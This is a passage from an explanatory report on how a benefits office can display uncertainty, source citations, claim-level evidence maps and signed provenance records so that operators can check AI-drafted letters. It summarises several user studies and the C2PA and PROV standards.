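- "The search found nothing about Medicaid."

Each message takes a few seconds to read, which is less time than an unsupported draft would take. The first message leads to a letter to the claimant, the second to a phone call and the third to another agency. A refusal may also omit a useful part of the answer that the documents support. An office can avoid this by having the assistant draft that part and state what the documents don't support.

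The stated reason can itself be wrong. On F1, a score that penalizes both missed and mistaken choices, Baidya's trained model reached 71.2% for answering and 63.4% for abstaining, but only 32.6% for asking. When asked for Iceland's GDP, the system had facts about the country's location and nickname but none about its economy, and it made up a figure. When another user asked about eligibility for a pension plan, the system identified two missing facts, the type of employment and the years of service, but asked only about the first. An office would want to request both in one letter, since each extra exchange delays the claimant's benefits.

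The operator and the claimant may need different versions of the reason. Chithari and colleagues, for example, told the Protein Data Bank's chatbot to leave internal staff names, jargon and system identifiers out of its replies to outside researchers. The operator works inside the office, so her message can name the circular that the search couldn't find.

### Numbers and colors for confidence

A screen can also show "85% confident", or shade text from pale to dark red. Both are quick to read, but people disagree about what the number means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight users of AI chatbots for *When Should I Trust This?*. Some took a confidence percentage as the probability that the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One participant assumed that high confidence meant the system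 had already verified the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 US adults who use AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and it came with one of five indicators or none. Three indicators showed confidence as a word label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a more prominent bubble. The other two showed source icons, alone or with a sentence such as a warning that few sources agreed.

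The confidence level made little difference to perceived accuracy. On a five-point scale, answers with a high-confidence indicator averaged 3.77 and answers with a low-confidence one averaged 3.62. This gap didn't vary detectably with the type of indicator. Word labels and source icons produced slightly more trust than percentages, even though most interviewees had preferred percentages. Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on trust. Participants only rated a screenshot and had nothing to approve or reject, so the experiment is better evidence about beliefs than about reliance.

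Even a well-calibrated confidence score may not help people judge individual answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work in which confidence scores brought people's trust into line with the system's accuracy but didn't improve their decisions, because they couldn't tell which answers with the same score were right. In Lee and See's terms, the scores improved the calibration of people's trust but not its resolution within a confidence band.

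### Does finer detail help?

One number for a whole answer can hide where the problem is, so a natural remedy is to show uncertainty in more detail. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* with 192 US participants, nearly all of them graduates and none in medical jobs. Each person answered eight hard medical questions with the help of AI answers, four of them right and four wrong. They could also follow links or search the web before deciding.

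The researchers assigned 48 people to each of four displays. One group saw no uncertainty information. Another saw a red bar with a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The last group saw individual words shaded red, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability. Everyone saw the same answer text.

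| Display | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link | Searched the web | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | no significant change | no significant change | 61.7% |
| Reasoning steps | 66.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% | 64.6% |
| Single words | 73.0% | no significant change | no significant change | 64.8% |

The word-level shading made people agree with the AI more often, by about six percentage points whether it was right or wrong, although a warning should make people agree less. Some participants found the shading a useful guide to what to check, while others called it "visual noise". The diagram of reasoning steps didn't increase agreement, but it made people check outside sources much less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram instead of checking. None of the displays significantly changed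 accuracy or the time people took.

These results should make an office cautious about adding detail, including the explanations that Mei and colleagues recommend. An operator who reads a well-organized explanation of why a sentence is doubtful may feel she has already checked the sentence. A short reason with a link to the relevant circular seems safer than a diagram.

But the level of detail may not have caused the differences, because the researchers also changed the picture and how they computed the uncertainty. They didn't correct the models' scores for overconfidence, and laypeople may have been unable to use even good warnings on such hard questions. The increase in agreement from word-level shading was only just statistically significant. *PaperTrail* cites an experiment in which word-level cues reduced over-reliance, but they often took people longer to use and didn't reliably improve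 appropriate reliance.

Word probabilities also don't measure scope. A model can give "30 days" a high probability because that deadline is common in its training data, even though no document in the office supports it. The study is therefore stronger evidence against word-by-word confidence shading than against a "no document found" mark.

### Removing the doubtful part

Do and Geyer tested the more drastic option of keeping doubtful text off the screen. They recruited 148 employees of their own company, IBM, in 22 countries. Participants played a journalist writing biographies with an AI system's help. Each read four of the ChatGPT biographies, in which about 43% of the facts were false. After each biography, they judged whether a given statement about the person was correct, and they could open the person's Wikipedia page to check.

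Each participant saw one of five versions. The plain version had no marks, another highlighted the false facts, and a third highlighted the true ones. The other two hid the false facts, either by replacing them with "[..]" or by making them vague, so that "moving to Paris in 1950" became "moving to another country in the 1950s".

| Version | Correct judgments | Trust in the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
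| Plain | 78% | 3.22 |
| False facts highlighted | 66% | 3.23 |
| True facts highlighted | 78% | 3.31 |
| False facts removed | 86% | 3.87 |
| False facts made vague | 90% | 3.87 |

Both hiding versions did better on both measures than the version that highlighted false facts. They also earned significantly more trust than plain text, but their lead in correct judgments was not statistically significant. Participants didn't rate the answers with gaps as significantly less complete. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), an earlier study that Do and Geyer both worked on, found that people preferred a display that colored every phrase by its factuality score. People evidently don't always prefer the display that helps them judge answers.

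The poor result for highlighted errors is puzzling, because human fact-checkers made the highlights, and a participant who rejected every highlighted fact would have made almost no mistakes. The highlights may have discouraged checking. People in that group opened the Wikipedia page for 37% of the biographies, compared with 58% in the plain group, but this difference could be due to chance.

The design also favored hiding because the researchers removed only false facts, so a statement's absence from the biography was a strong clue that it was false. A real detector would remove true statements as well. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 sentences lack support, and that a detector flags 80% of these and 10% of the others. It would remove 135 sentences, 95 of them supported, and leave 10 unsupported sentences unmarked. An operator who had learned to treat missing text as false would then be wrong about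 most of the removed sentences.

### Choosing between a number, a state and a gap

A number keeps information that a state discards. Two drafts may both be marked "answered from the documents" even if one only just passed the check. But a scope signal is mostly for deciding what to do next, and a number doesn't show what a draft needs. Two drafts at 60% could need different work if one lacks the claimant's hours of work and the other relies on an expired table. The office can still use the score without showing it, for example to send the most doubtful drafts to its most experienced operator. If it does show a number, a count from its own graded sample, such as "experts found errors in 9 of the last 200 drafts with this mark", is harder to misread than "95% confident".

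The case for withholding is strongest when the reader is in a hurry or can't check. The operator can check, and finding the detector's mistakes is part of her job. If a true sentence is withheld because the detector wrongly flagged it, she can't correct the mistake. Do and Geyer say their findings don't apply to high-stakes decisions where human oversight is essential, and letters about someone's benefits probably qualify.

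They do suggest a compromise in which the reader can reveal the hidden text. In the cash-gift letter, the assistant could replace sentence 4 with "[Deadline: no document found]" and show the model's original wording when the operator clicks on the gap. A rushed operator could no longer send the 30-day deadline with a single click if the approve button stayed off until she filled or deleted the gap. Neither experiment tested this design. At the detector rates above, the operator would have to restore more than two good sentences for every unsupported one it stopped. An office might therefore keep gaps for dates, amounts and deadlines, where a wrong detail does the most harm, and use an ordinary mark for everything else.

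## Linking an answer to the documents behind it

A label such as "From the income manual" identifies a document, but the operator still has to check whether the document supports the draft. The page on gifts of groceries doesn't support the draft about cash gifts. She would notice this if she read the page, and whether she reads it depends partly on whether the link opens the front of a manual, a single paragraph, or the evidence for one claim.

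### From whole documents to single claims

The times in this table are estimates based on an assumed reading speed of four words a second and manual pages of 400 words. They are for an operator checking the five-sentence letter in which only the deadline lacks a source.

| What the link opens | What she can verify | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A 20-page manual | That the document exists, belongs to the office and is in force | Seconds, but about 33 minutes to read it all for the rule |
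| A highlighted passage of 40 words | Whether those words back the sentence beside them | 10 seconds, or 40 with another 120 words of context |
| A passage for each claim | Whether each claim has backing, and which claims have none | 40 seconds for four passages, plus a search for the deadline |

Few operators would read the whole manual, since they can search it for a keyword. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) describes journalists who do something similar. They use a language model to extract officers' names from police use-of-force records covering more than 3,500 cases, and often check the results by hand in documents dozens of pages long. A custom keyword search cut their review time by a factor of seven, but it missed many relevant passages and returned many irrelevant ones.

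A highlighted passage saves the most time when someone is checking a single sentence, but it hides the text around it. For example, "Gifts from relatives are not income" may appear under a heading that limits the rule to goods. The link should therefore open the document at the passage, with the heading visible, instead of copying the passage into a pop-up box.

In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested links to exact passages with 26 creative professionals developing stories about climate change. In both versions of the tool, numbered citations opened the source document. One version also let people click a quotation to jump to its place in the source, and underlined the quotation in green, yellow or red according to how closely it matched the source text.

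Participants hovered over citations and quotations 21 times on average with the underlines, compared with 3.5 times without them. Part of this increase is due to the design, because quotations in the plain version weren't interactive, so people had less to hover over. The number of documents opened rose only from 1.8 to 2.6 per person, which could be chance. Quick looks of under 30 seconds rose more clearly, from 0.35 to 1.31 per person. A quick look may be enough to confirm a quotation when the link goes to the right line.

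The warning colors were mostly accurate. Xu and colleagues reviewed all 84 quotations with yellow or red underlines and found 79 of them wrong. They didn't review the other 1,256, so the study doesn't show how many wrong quotations had green underlines.

### How often the cited page supports the claim

A link can be dead or invented. It can also open a page on another subject, or a page on the right subject that doesn't support the claim. The last failure is the hardest to notice, and recent tests suggest it is also the most common.

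Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models as research agents, which search the web and write reports with citations. They drew on 130 research questions. A program extracted each cited sentence and fetched the page behind the link, and a language model then judged whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the sentence. Four of the models show the pattern:

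| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

An operator who clicks a link and sees a page on the right topic has therefore learned little about the claim.

Letting models search more reduced the share of their claims that were supported. When Onweller and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's limit on tool calls from 2 to 10, that share fell from 78.6% to 45.9%, and at a limit of 150 it was 16.7%. Claude Opus 4.6's share fell less, from 80.0% at 2 calls to 57.9% at 150. Links kept working and pages stayed relevant throughout. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when they combine many sources, which is plausible, but the experiment didn't test that explanation directly.

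Their strict scoring probably lowered the results in the last column. The judge had to fail a claim when uncertain, and a citation at the end of a passage was treated as covering every uncited sentence before it. A writer who meant the citation to cover only the last sentence would lose points for the others.

Other tests give quite different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark where citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. It also cites one built from real Perplexity usage, where the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, cite a range of 40% to 80% from another test. The tests differ in their questions, the systems they cover and how they define a good citation, so a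 "citation accuracy" figure means very little without the name of the test.

None of these figures carries over to the benefits office. Onweller and colleagues left out systems that cite an organization's internal documents, and an assistant with 400 vetted documents has fewer ways to go wrong than one that searches the web. The office can measure its own rate by having someone check 100 cited sentences against the linked documents. If the documents support 90 of them, the true rate is probably between about 83% and 94%.

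### Support is different from use

A citation that supports a claim gives the operator grounds to accept it, but it doesn't show that the model took the claim from the cited document. Suppose the assistant writes "You have 10 days to report it" from general knowledge, and software then searches the 400 documents for a match and attaches the circular on deadlines. The circular supports the sentence, so the operator can approve it. But if the deadline changes next month, the model may well write "10 days" again, because it never used the circular.

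So support matters for approving this letter, while use matters for predicting the next one and for working out where an error came from.

Some citations are deliberately added after the answer is written. For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) took finished answers from ChatGPT, ran them through a Google search and attached the top results. Such a citation may support the answer, but the model can't have used it when writing.

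An answer can also fail to cite a page that supports one of its claims. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) compared the claims in agents' answers with everything their searches returned. Some claims were supported by a page cited elsewhere in the answer, and others only by a page that the answer never cited. Still others had no support in the results and may have come from the model's memory. In ChatGPT's answers, claims backed by their own citation had a factuality score of 3.47, and claims backed only by an uncited page had 3.33. A missing citation was therefore only a weak sign that a claim was false, provided the search had found support for it.

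Asking a model what it used to produce an answer works badly. Lin and colleagues asked three models which sentences had produced their answers, then put the same question to a model with only those sentences. The original answer came back 65% of the time for GPT-4o mini, 74% for GPT-4o and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash. Newer models may do better.

Lin and colleagues' own system, BLIP, makes this test the definition of provenance. Let *T* be the full text, *Q* the question and *A* the answer that model *L* gives. BLIP looks for a selection of sentences *P* from *T* that satisfies

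$$L(P,Q) \equiv A \quad\text{and}\quad L(P \setminus \{s\},Q) \not\equiv A \ \text{ for every sentence } s \text{ in } P$$

The same model must give an equivalent answer from *P* alone, and removing any one sentence from *P* must change the answer. Deleting sentences one at a time and asking again each time can find *P*, but on texts averaging 9,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) this took over two hours and cost more than 100 times as much as the original question. BLIP first cuts the text down quickly, for example by ranking passages by relevance, and then trims what remains, at a cost comparable to asking the question once.

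For the cash-gift draft, BLIP might return a sentence like "Groceries from a relative are not income." The operator would see that this sentence is about groceries, not the cash in the question. A selection that reproduces a wrong answer is useful because it shows her what could have caused the error.

It still doesn't prove that the model used those sentences. A manual may state the same rule in two places, and either would reproduce the answer, which is why BLIP can return several selections. If the model already knows the answer, almost any text might reproduce it. When two answers differ in wording, a language model decides whether they are equivalent. In Lin and colleagues' tests, such judgments were right about 94% of the time, so their guarantee that the selection reproduces the answer is weaker than it sounds.

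### How PaperTrail maps claims to evidence

The *PaperTrail* paper is mainly about a system of the same name, which shows researchers how an answer's claims relate to the claims in a set of scientific papers. It works in four steps:

1. Before anyone asks a question, Gemini 2.5 Pro goes through each paper and lists its claims. Each claim has to be a single checkable statement that makes sense on its own. Software then collects the sentences in the paper whose similarity score with the claim exceeds 0.75, as candidate evidence.
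2. When a researcher asks a question, a model writes an answer, and a separate call to Gemini splits the answer into claims and the evidence given for each.
3. A similarity search narrows the papers' claims to those close to the question. Gemini picks the relevant ones and pairs them with claims in the answer that mean the same thing.
4. Software compares the evidence in the answer with the evidence from the papers and flags it as possibly unsupported if the similarity score is below 0.55.

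The screen then shows a teal card for each relevant claim that the answer included and a red card for each one it omitted. A bar at the top shows the share of relevant claims included. The red cards are the main difference between this display and a source link, which doesn't show what an answer left out. In the benefits office, a red card reading "Recipients must report cash gifts within 10 days" would be very helpful beside a letter that never mentions a deadline.

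The developers chose the 0.55 threshold by trying values on only five examples, and kept it low so that users wouldn't tire of alerts. The larger problem, as with retrieval scores, is that two texts on the same subject can score high even when they disagree. "You have 30 days to report it" and "You have 10 days to report it" would probably score far above 0.55. Rasheed and colleagues make the same objection to similarity scores in general, since a paper that refutes a treatment mentions the same treatment and symptom as one that supports it. PaperTrail avoids part of this problem by having Gemini pair the claims, but it flags evidence based on similarity alone.

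The cards also depend on how well Gemini extracts claims. The developers compared its output with two existing lists of claims. Precision, the share of extracted claims that matched the list, was 0.69 for the first list and 0.63 for the second. Recall, the share of listed claims that Gemini found, was 0.62 and 0.88. At face value, a precision of 0.63 would mean that more than a third of the extracted claims were spurious.

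Both lists were imperfect. An older language model had written one of them, and the other labeled whole sentences, while PaperTrail splits a sentence into several claims. When the developers looked at the extracted claims that had no match in the second list, most were valid, so the real precision is probably higher than 0.63 to 0.69, but nobody has measured how much higher. The evaluation covered only extraction, so it doesn't show how often PaperTrail puts a claim on a card of the wrong color.

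### What 26 NASA researchers did with PaperTrail

The developers tested the system on 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each person edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words, based on four papers about Mars exploration. They used PaperTrail for one draft. For the other, they used a plainer screen that showed the original source text when they clicked a highlighted sentence in an answer. The study therefore compares a claim map with a passage link and doesn't test an answer without sources.

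| Measure | Passage link | PaperTrail | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | Yes |
| Reliance on the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | No |
| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | No |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | Yes |

People trusted the model less after using PaperTrail, but they kept about as much of its draft. The developers suggest participants became more skeptical but didn't have the time or energy to act on their doubts. More than half mentioned time pressure, because the instructions asked them to aim for 20 minutes per task. New questions took about 90 seconds to answer, so a participant could ask at most 13 in that time, even with no reading or editing.

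The measure of reliance is also a poor guide to whether people accepted errors. It compares the original draft *x* with the edited version *y*, after removing very common words:

$$\text{reliance} = 1 - \frac{\text{words added, deleted or replaced}}{\max(|x|,|y|)}$$

If the benefits operator corrects "30 days" to "10 days" in a letter with 40 counted words, her reliance score is 0.975, close to the maximum, even though she has fixed the only error. Her score would be much lower if she rewrote the other sentences for tone and left the deadline alone, but the letter would still be wrong. The unchanged score in the NASA study shows that people edited about as much with PaperTrail as without it, but not whether their edits were better or worse.

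Xu and colleagues used the same trust questionnaire, also with 26 people, and got the opposite result. Trust rose from 4.58 with plain quotations to 5.11 with colored, clickable ones. One possible reason is that people partly rated the model by how much red they saw. PaperTrail put every omitted claim on a red card, while about 94% of the quotations in Xu and colleagues' study had green underlines. Neither study tested this explanation or checked whether people's trust moved closer to the model's real accuracy.

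### Checking the search as well as the answer

A claim map can show that a draft matches its evidence even when that evidence is wrong for the question. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for tracing errors further back. The system answers food scientists' questions from FoodAtlas, a database of links between foods, chemicals and diseases that software extracted from more than 155,000 papers. An error can arise because the answer misrepresents the retrieved facts, the search was for the wrong thing, or the database is wrong or incomplete.

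The search can go wrong before it retrieves anything. The system rewrites questions to fit the database, which can change their meaning. For example, "Is there evidence that honey helps with cough?" might become "Which chemicals in honey are negatively correlated with cough?" When someone asked why spinach is good for gout, the system recognized gout but not spinach. On an earlier version of the screen, the only sign of this was a missing row in a table.

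Lee and colleagues first watched five people use that earlier version. They saw signs that people anchored on the answer and gave too much credit to evidence in neat tables. VArify therefore shows the evidence before the answer. Users can also correct the search and generate the answer again, which is more useful than a warning if a bad search caused the error.

Six people with food-science experience then tried VArify. They traced some discrepancies back to the search and used their own knowledge to spot gaps in the database. This was an observational study with no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether the evidence-first order catches more errors. If reading the evidence takes 40 seconds per draft, a queue of 40 drafts would take the benefits operator about 27 minutes longer.

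Lee and colleagues also found that displaying retrieved evidence can't help users notice a missing fact if it is absent from both the search results and their own knowledge. For example, an operator who has never heard of the circular on deadlines won't notice that it is missing from the results.

### Whether sources make people more careful

Experiments on source links seem to contradict each other. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed a representative sample of 4,927 US adults AI-generated search answers on subjects such as gun control and adult vaccines. Participants rated each answer on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness, and said how willing they would be to share it. References raised both trust and willingness to share, and invented or broken references raised them as much as valid ones. Color highlighting of the model's confidence lowered both,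 even when it marked high confidence.

Ding and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate its answers from 1 to 10. Answers with valid citations were rated 0.39 points higher than answers with none. Random citations, taken from other people's questions, lowered the rating by 0.27 points compared with valid ones. Answers with random citations therefore scored about 0.13 points higher than answers with none, a difference that could be noise. Taken at face value, the results show that these participants noticed bad citations, unlike the participants in Li and Aral's study.

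The details make this doubtful. Each citation appeared as a bare numeral, and people had to hover over it to see the web address, which they did for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%). Until someone hovers, a random citation looks the same as a valid one. Checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 points below the average for all answers with citations. Because people checked only about a tenth of answers, those answers would have had to lose about 2.7 points each to account for the whole 0.27-point drop. The analysis also treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes differences between groups look more certain than they are. The penalty for random citations may therefore be partly chance, and the two studies may not disagree much.

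*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim and colleagues, reports the most encouraging result. When participants answered factual questions with a language model's help, clickable sources made them rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones, while explanations from the model increased reliance on both. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that this is because a source makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation can make it feel complete without helping anyone check it.

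Much of the conflict with Li and Aral comes from the studies measuring different things. Li and Aral asked participants for their opinions of an answer but gave them no decision to get right. Kim and colleagues measured whether people accepted right and wrong answers. Both results can be true of the same person, who may think better of an answer because it has a link and then reject it after opening the link.

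The choice of measure doesn't explain everything. Blanchard and colleagues also describe an experiment in which an intervention focused on sources made people more skeptical of AI in general but didn't significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims. Trust also has some bearing on behavior. Li and Aral found that people with more trust in AI search spent less time evaluating its results.

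The task probably explains much of the rest, because it affects how often people open the sources, and they can't use a source to catch an error without opening it. In Villavicencio and colleagues' medical quiz, where people had to choose an answer, they clicked a link about 56% of the time when they saw no uncertainty display. Ding and colleagues' participants only had to give a rating, and they checked about 10% of answers. Like the quiz-takers, the benefits operator has to find the right answer, but she also has a long queue. If she rarely opens the links, the office should expect them to have the same effect as in Li and Aral's study and make her more comfortable with both right and wrong drafts.

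### Measuring whether an answer can be audited

Rasheed and colleagues propose a standard for measuring how well people can check an AI system's claims. They start from the premise that verifying an answer should take far less effort than producing it. The assistant saves the operator very little work if she has to redo the research to approve a letter.

They define four measures, and the table applies them to the cash-gift letter. Suppose that sentences 1, 2, 3 and 5 each cite a passage, and that the passage for sentence 3 covers reporting online and by phone but not at a branch. Suppose also that checking each cited sentence takes half a minute and finding the real deadline takes six minutes.

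| Measure | Definition | Cash-gift letter |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Share of claims with a complete path back to a source | 4 of 5 (0.80) |
| Provenance soundness | Share of citations whose source supports the claim | 3 of 4 (0.75) |
| Contradiction transparency | Share of conflicts between sources that the answer reports | No conflicts, so no score |
| Audit effort | Average time an expert needs to verify a claim | 1.6 minutes |

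Coverage and soundness have to be measured together. An assistant could reach full coverage by attaching a real manual to every sentence, and only the soundness score would show that the manuals didn't support the sentences. Onweller and colleagues tested web agents that come close to this. Nearly every link worked, but for most models only about half of the claims were supported.

Contradiction transparency measures how many of the conflicts among the retrieved sources an answer discloses. Ordinary citations can hide these conflicts. If the search had returned an old circular giving a 30-day deadline and a new one giving 10 days, and the letter had mentioned only the 30 days, the score would be 0 of 1. In the case of the letter above, the search never found the circular with the 10-day deadline, so there is no conflict to count and the missing document does not lower the letter's score.

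Rasheed and colleagues illustrate their measures with two invented systems. The one with hidden reasoning scores 0.33 for coverage, 0.25 for soundness and 0 for contradiction transparency, while the one with a full record scores 1.0 on all three. The researchers haven't yet shown that real systems with better scores are easier to check. The soundness score also requires a cut-off for how strongly a source must support a claim, and a way to judge that strength. In their example, a trained model judges it, so the model's mistakes affect the score.

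Audit effort is the measure closest to what the benefits office cares about, but measuring it requires timing people at work. As a quick substitute, Rasheed and colleagues suggest counting the steps and sources in each claim's record. That count could badly mislead an office. The deadline in sentence 4 has no recorded steps or sources, so it would count as the easiest claim in the letter to check, although it takes six of the eight minutes.

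## Signed records of where an answer came from

A provenance chain records how an answer was produced, from the original documents through the search, the model and its tools to the text on the screen. It shows which version of the income manual the assistant searched last week, what else the model received, and whether a program changed the draft afterwards. A source link only opens the manual as it stands today. People can rely on these records only if they can tell whether someone has altered them, which hashes and digital signatures make possible.

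### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short string of characters that a fixed calculation produces from a text or file. SHA-256, a common method, always produces 64 characters, however long the input is. The hash of "hello world" starts with b94d27b9, and the hash of "Hello World" starts with a591a6d4. Anyone who runs the calculation on the same text gets the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different texts with the same hash. If the benefits office stores a letter's hash in October, it can check in March whether a copy is identical to the original.

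A hash doesn't stop someone who can change both the letter and the stored hash. A digital signature does, because making one requires a private key that only the signer has, while anyone can check it with the matching public key. RSA, a long-established signature method, works the same way with tiny numbers as with real ones. Suppose the public key is the pair 3 and 33, the private key is 7, and a toy hash turns the letter into the number 4. The signer raises 4 to the power of 7 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33:

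$$4^{7} \bmod 33 = 16$$

The signature is 16, and it travels with the letter. The verifier reverses the calculation with the public key:

$$16^{3} \bmod 33 = 4$$

The verifier then hashes the letter again. If the result is still 4, the signature is valid. If someone has changed "10 days" to "30 days" and the hash is now 9, the signature fails. A forger would need a number whose cube leaves a remainder of 9, and with numbers this small, they could quickly find 15 by trying them all. Real RSA keys have more than 600 digits, and no known method could find such a number on today's computers in a reasonable time.

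The verifier also has to know who owns the public key. A certificate links a key to a named person or organization. Certificates expire after a set time, and the issuer can revoke one earlier, for example if someone steals the private key.

### A chain for the cash-gift letter

The office could keep six signed records for the five-sentence letter about the cash gift. Suppose the assistant also used a tool to confirm that the claimant has an open case, and that a house-style program then changed "office" to "branch".

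| Record | What it contains | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Policy document | Title, version, date in force, hash of the file | The policy department |
| 2. Retrieved passages | Hash of the question, and each passage's position and hash | The search service |
| 3. Tool call | Tool name, the request, hash of the result, time | The case system |
| 4. Model run | Model name and version, settings, hashes of the full input and the output | The server that runs the model |
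| 5. Automatic edit | The rule applied, hashes of the text before and after | The house-style program |
| 6. Displayed text | Hash of the letter on the screen, letter number, time | The review screen |

Each record also includes the hashes of the records it builds on. For example, record 4 contains the hashes of records 2 and 3, so if someone swaps in a different search result, the hashes will no longer match.

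If an outside company runs the model and doesn't sign its output, the office can sign only what it sent and what it got back. It has to take the company's word for which version of the model it used.

### How a verifier finds a break

A verifier is a program that goes through the chain in four steps:

1. It checks every signature with the signer's public key, and checks that the signer is on the office's list.
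2. It hashes each stored document and text again and compares the results with the records.
3. It follows the links between records and looks for any that lead nowhere.
4. It hashes the letter on the screen and compares the result with record 6.

If someone replaces the stored income manual, its hash no longer matches record 1. If they also edit record 1 to match the new file, the policy department's signature no longer verifies. If they delete record 5, record 6 still contains record 5's hash, so the verifier reports a missing link.

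Some gaps are harder to find. Nothing points to record 6, so if someone deletes it, the other five records still fit together. The office needs a separate list of letter numbers to notice the loss. An action can also go unrecorded without breaking a link if no later text depends on it. For example, the assistant might use a tool to email the claimant, and nothing might record the call. To reveal that gap, the email system would have to keep its own numbered records.

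A person with all the private keys could rewrite the whole chain consistently. To prevent this, the office can send each chain's final hash to an outside service that signs it with the time. If the office keeps the hash of last year's rate table but deletes the table, the verifier has nothing to hash, so that check of the chain is unresolved.

### A wrong letter with a valid chain

The letter with the wrong 30-day deadline would pass all four steps, because the manual is unaltered, the model did write "30 days", and nobody has changed the text since. The original draft, which cited the page about groceries, would pass too.

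A valid chain shows that the named signers made these records and that the records and the text haven't changed since. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* that a valid signature doesn't certify that the signed statements are true. It also doesn't show that the manual is correct, that the passages support the letter, or that the model drew a sound conclusion from them. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) note in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, that readers' trust in signed content still depends on how much they trust the signer.

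The chain is more useful once someone has found a mistake. Record 2 shows that the search never returned the circular on deadlines, so the office knows to fix the search. If a rate table turns out to have contained a wrong figure, the office can use the table's hash to find every letter whose chain includes it.

### Standards for the records

The office can use an existing format called PROV, a vocabulary for describing how things came about, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013. PROV covers entities (such as documents and drafts), activities (such as a search), agents (the people, organizations or programs responsible), and the relations between them. In PROV's terms, the draft "was generated by" the model run, the model run "used" the passages, and each passage "was derived from" a manual. These shared names let an auditor's software read chains from different systems.

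PROV doesn't supply signatures, so the office would have to add them. In PROV, "used" means only that the passages were in the model's input, whether or not they affected the answer.

Software publishing offers a working model for signed records of what automated agents do. The download page for Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* includes a signed build record for each file. The record gives the file's SHA-256 hash, the exact version of the source code, the automated workflow that built the file and the event that triggered the workflow. The record also has an entry in a public log, which makes it hard to replace unnoticed. A signed record of a tool call could have the same parts, with the tool's result in place of the file.

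The best-known standard for signed histories comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Its records, called Content Credentials, mostly describe images, audio and video. *Content Credentials* (2026), version 2.3 of the specification, describes the basic unit as a manifest with three parts. An assertion store holds individual statements, such as which tool created the file. A claim lists those statements, and a signature covers the claim.

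One of the statements is a hash of the file, which ties the manifest to the file's content. Because the manifest usually sits inside the file, the hash has to skip some bytes, known as the exclusion range. A file that builds on an earlier one normally includes the earlier file's manifest as an "ingredient". If the benefits office sent its letter as a PDF, the income manual could be an ingredient with its own signature from the policy department.

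### How far C2PA covers text

C2PA's coverage of text is recent and uneven. Young and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that its secure metadata works only for text in formats with room for it, such as Office documents and PDFs. But version 2.3, which came out that same month, already had a method for plain text. Encypher, the company that maintains the software library, lists three methods in version 2.4, from April:

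- A web page can carry the manifest, or a link to it, in its header.
- Structured text, such as source code, can carry it in a comment.
- Plain text can carry it as invisible characters at the end.

The invisible characters are variation selectors, which normally choose between different forms of a character. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, has 256 of them, one for each possible value of a byte. Software translates the manifest into these characters one byte at a time. The characters can survive copying and pasting, which would strip out metadata stored elsewhere in a file. To check the text, a verifier removes the invisible characters and hashes the rest.

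The method is clumsy for short answers. With a 10,000-byte manifest, the cash-gift letter would have about 210 visible characters and 10,000 invisible ones. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, Constable and Hadley (2026) told Unicode's technical committee that C2PA uses valid characters in a way that breaks the rules for variation selectors, though they accepted that this is unlikely to disrupt searching or the display of text. According to *c2pa_unstructured_text*, another software library for the method, the specification reserves the method for cases where no other is feasible.

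The benefits office may not need to embed manifests. C2PA's implementation guidance allows storing them separately for formats such as text. While a draft is inside the office's own system, a database entry under the letter's number is enough. Embedding becomes useful when the letter is sent out, and by then it can be a PDF.

Under any of these methods, when the operator corrects "30 days" to "10 days", the hash changes and the signature becomes invalid. The system therefore has to sign a new record of her edit and link it to the old chain. Otherwise the screen would mark the corrected letter as altered and the incorrect original as valid.

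### Four levels of detail

C2PA's guidance for designers recommends showing provenance at four levels, so that most readers see a small mark and only specialists see everything. The table adapts these levels for the letter.

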